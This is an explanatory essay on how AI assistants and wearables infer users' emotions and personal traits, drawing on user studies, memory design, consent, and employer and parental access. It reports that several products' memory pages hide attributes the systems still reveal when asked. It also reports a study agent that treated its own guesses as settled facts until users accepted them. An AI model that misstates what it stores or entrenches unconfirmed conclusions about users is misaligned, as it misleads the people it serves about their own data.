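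Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried TalkTuner. After six turns, its guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time, whereas the probes had scored over 90 per cent on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. Participants strongly wanted to see what the model had inferred about them (6.1 out of 7), although five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. One woman got better answers after telling the system she was male, and said this made her sad.

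A panel like this would be harder to use for emotions. People know their own age, so they can tell when the panel gets it wrong, but they may defer to a label such as "anxious, 70 per cent". As with guesses made in the chat, it is safer to show how the reply changed than to name the feeling.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a successor called Latent Mirror. With it, a user who wondered why an assistant kept suggesting low-sodium recipes could trace the suggestions to an assumption about their health and change that assumption. But a display may please people without helping them. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designing chatbots saw predictions of the personality their instructions would produce. The display increased their trust but did not change their behaviour in the way the researchers had expected.

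A memory page can also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) compared what AI products displayed on their memory pages with what they revealed when asked about specific personal attributes. ChatGPT's page showed about 40 per cent of the attributes in the test and Claude's about 25 per cent. Gemini and Copilot displayed none, but revealed about a third when asked specific questions. A user who finds nothing about their health on such a page may wrongly conclude that the system has kept no health information.

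### What people say they accept, and what they do

People object most strongly when an employer does the inferring. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers, who saw emotion inference as a deep violation of privacy. It could also force them to display the feelings their employer wanted, for example by smiling when they were upset. The University of Michigan School of Information describes a survey in which a third of workers saw no benefit to themselves in hypothetical workplace uses of emotion inference. It also quotes a participant with several health conditions, who said that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

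Better accuracy would not remove all of these objections. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues argue that some harms to workers would persist even if the software were accurate and unbiased. In a 2020 study, Nazanin Andalibi and Justin Buss interviewed 13 American social media users, many of whom found emotion recognition invasive and frightening. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of Andalibi's wider research, reports that people find even accurate inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency. It suggests designing for ambiguity, which would leave people some room to keep their feelings unclear.

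In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that a program had drawn from their own chats. They were generally comfortable with the inferences, giving an average rating of 4 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 had at least one that made them uncomfortable. Inferences that were both intrusive and surprising scored 1.7, while those that were neither scored 4.8. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to an inference that she might be socially isolated.

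Of the uncomfortable inferences that participants clearly judged right or wrong, 22 were wrong and 15 were right, so perfect accuracy would have fixed only about six in ten. Participants wanted a way to correct wrong inferences and, for some accurate ones, limits on who could use them. Their average comfort was 3.75 with use by the AI platform itself, 2.58 with use by advertisers, and 2.34 with use by outside tools that act on the user's behalf.

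People also seem more permissive in practice than workers do in interviews. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21 per cent of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, though much of it was minor, such as an age given with a question about diet. This is probably partly because people choose to use a chatbot and benefit from it immediately, while employers choose the monitoring and can dismiss workers. The samples also differ, since the ChatGPT users in these studies had agreed to provide their chat histories, which very private people would be less likely to do.

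Heavy use is also weak evidence that users consent to inference. Several of TalkTuner's users had not known that a chatbot could make inferences about them. Someone who describes a symptom has accepted that the system will read it, but may not expect the system to keep a lasting record or draw a conclusion about their mental health.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. A 2025 survey by Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, described by the University of Michigan School of Information, found that people of colour were generally more comfortable with emotion AI than white people, but not in job interviews or public spaces.

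### A watch and earbuds that start the conversation

A system that senses continuously doesn't wait for a person to decide to say something. *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* (Popa, 2026) describes UbiMyTherapist, a University of Ottawa system tested with 24 people. It uses heart rate variability, tone of voice and written text to maintain a "digital twin", a continuously updated computer model of the wearer, and offers support before the wearer asks. The argument for this approach is that stressed people often find it hard to seek help or explain what is wrong.

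Inferring emotions from a wearable device takes away a good deal of the wearer's privacy. Wearers can't edit their heartbeat the way they can reword a message before sending it, and a microphone that analyses their speech may pick up other people who never agreed to it. El-Tawil and colleagues found that tone of voice is a poor guide to how agitated a speaker feels.

Suppose such a device checks for stress every 15 minutes over a 16-hour day, and its wearer is stressed at 4 of the 64 checks. If it detects three-quarters of the stressed moments and wrongly flags a tenth of the others, it will offer support nine times a day, six of them mistakenly. If it stores every result, it will have more than 23,000 labels after a year, which together reveal much more than any single reading. These accuracy figures are invented, but the number of labels depends only on how often the device checks.

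*Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) reports that mental health experts who tried a similar chatbot, EmBot, wanted it to disclose how accurate its sensing was and why it had started a conversation. A watch could follow that advice by turning its guess into a question, such as "Your heart rate has been up for 20 minutes. Exercise, stress or something else?" It could process the signal on the device, delete it, and, if the wearer agrees, keep only the answer. The wearer should be able to pause the sensing without giving a reason, since the reason would itself reveal something. If most wearers ignore the prompts or answer "exercise", the device is interrupting them for little benefit.

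### Using a guess once, storing it or showing it

For an ordinary assistant, the best default is to use a guess about a user's feelings for one reply, then discard it. The programmer gets a shorter answer, and the guess doesn't affect later conversations or appear in a data breach. However, nobody can find out afterward why the reply was short. If the assistant gives curt answers to a group of users whose writing it misreads, the logs won't show the cause. Developers can test for this with invented messages, without storing real users' moods. If users keep asking for more detail across sessions, the assistant is probably repeating the same wrong guess.

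Storing information with consent makes sense when the information is useful over time. Someone may want a mental health app to notice a decline over several weeks, which therapists often miss. Storing a preference for short answers saves the user from repeating it. The system should ask for consent when it has something specific to store, with a question such as "Shall I keep answers short from now on?", because a general agreement at sign-up gives users little idea of what they are accepting. A developer can check whether consent is working by asking some users what they think the system has stored and comparing their answers with the record, since users who are surprised by the record did not really agree to it.

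Letting users see and correct a stored guess helps when they can judge it and the correction takes effect. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began giving users a summary of its memory that they can correct in June 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* adds that users can also see, edit or delete the information behind a particular answer. These per-answer controls are probably more useful than a long settings page because they appear when the user has a reason to care. To test whether corrections take effect, a reviewer should correct an entry and then make a request that would reveal the old assumption. If that assumption still shapes the reply, the correction changed only the displayed entry.

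### Memory across sessions

Memory saves people from explaining themselves again, and *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that it improved replies. But memory also increased what others could infer about users, and the increase grew with each session. The study's agent brought up earlier conclusions as if they were settled, and users confirmed them or did not challenge them. For example, an assistant that once guessed the programmer was overworked might ask, "Since work is so stressful, shall I keep this short?" The programmer says yes because they want a short answer, and the assistant takes this as confirmation that work is stressful. In the study, this loop entrenched wrong information, and users could not escape it on their own.

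OpenAI's new system updates memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore". Feelings are harder to update because they have no known end date. A developer can avoid this problem by deleting records of them at the end of the session unless the user asks otherwise. If the assistant keeps something, it should record the date and what the user said. "On 5 December, asked for the fix without an explanation" is much less likely to mislead than "impatient".

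Limiting where a system uses a memory may work better than filtering users' messages. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* found that even ideal filtering reduced exposure only by making replies worse. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) instead controls how a system stores, retrieves and uses sensitive details, and reports better personalisation with less unnecessary exposure. With such controls, a note about a user's divorce would stay out of a conversation about a database. Failures are easy to recognise because the assistant brings up something personal that is unrelated to the request.

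### Employers, parents and training data

An employer might want to know which teams are under strain, and a manager who learns this early could reduce the workload. But employees can't freely refuse, whether the system infers stress or asks about it. Participants in a study by Corvite and colleagues expected either to accept the monitoring, partly by managing the emotions they showed, or to refuse, for example by quitting. Employers should therefore see results only for groups large enough to hide individuals. If two members of a three-person team are on holiday, the team's average reveals the third person's mood. If staff report being "fine" month after month while sick leave and resignations rise, they are probably saying what they think the employer wants to hear.

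Parents have a stronger claim to know when a young child is in danger, but a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop confiding in the assistant. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it kept teenagers' conversations private from their parents but allowed for alerts about signs of serious danger. This is better than a daily mood report, which would expose ordinary unhappiness and might still miss a crisis. The service should tell the teenager about the alerts in advance. If a teenager's personal conversations drop suddenly after a parent links an account, the teenager may have moved them to a service with fewer safeguards.

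Reusing conversations for training could improve future models, especially where users have corrected a guess about their feelings. But people who agree to an adapted reply have not agreed to training, and a company can delete a stored memory much more easily than it can remove that memory's influence from a trained model. Uncorrected guesses are also poor training data. If a developer counts a user's silence as agreement, the next model will learn to repeat the previous one's mistakes. It will match the stored labels more often but match new self-reports no better than before. Developers should ask separately for permission to train on emotional conversations, and leave out any label the user never saw.
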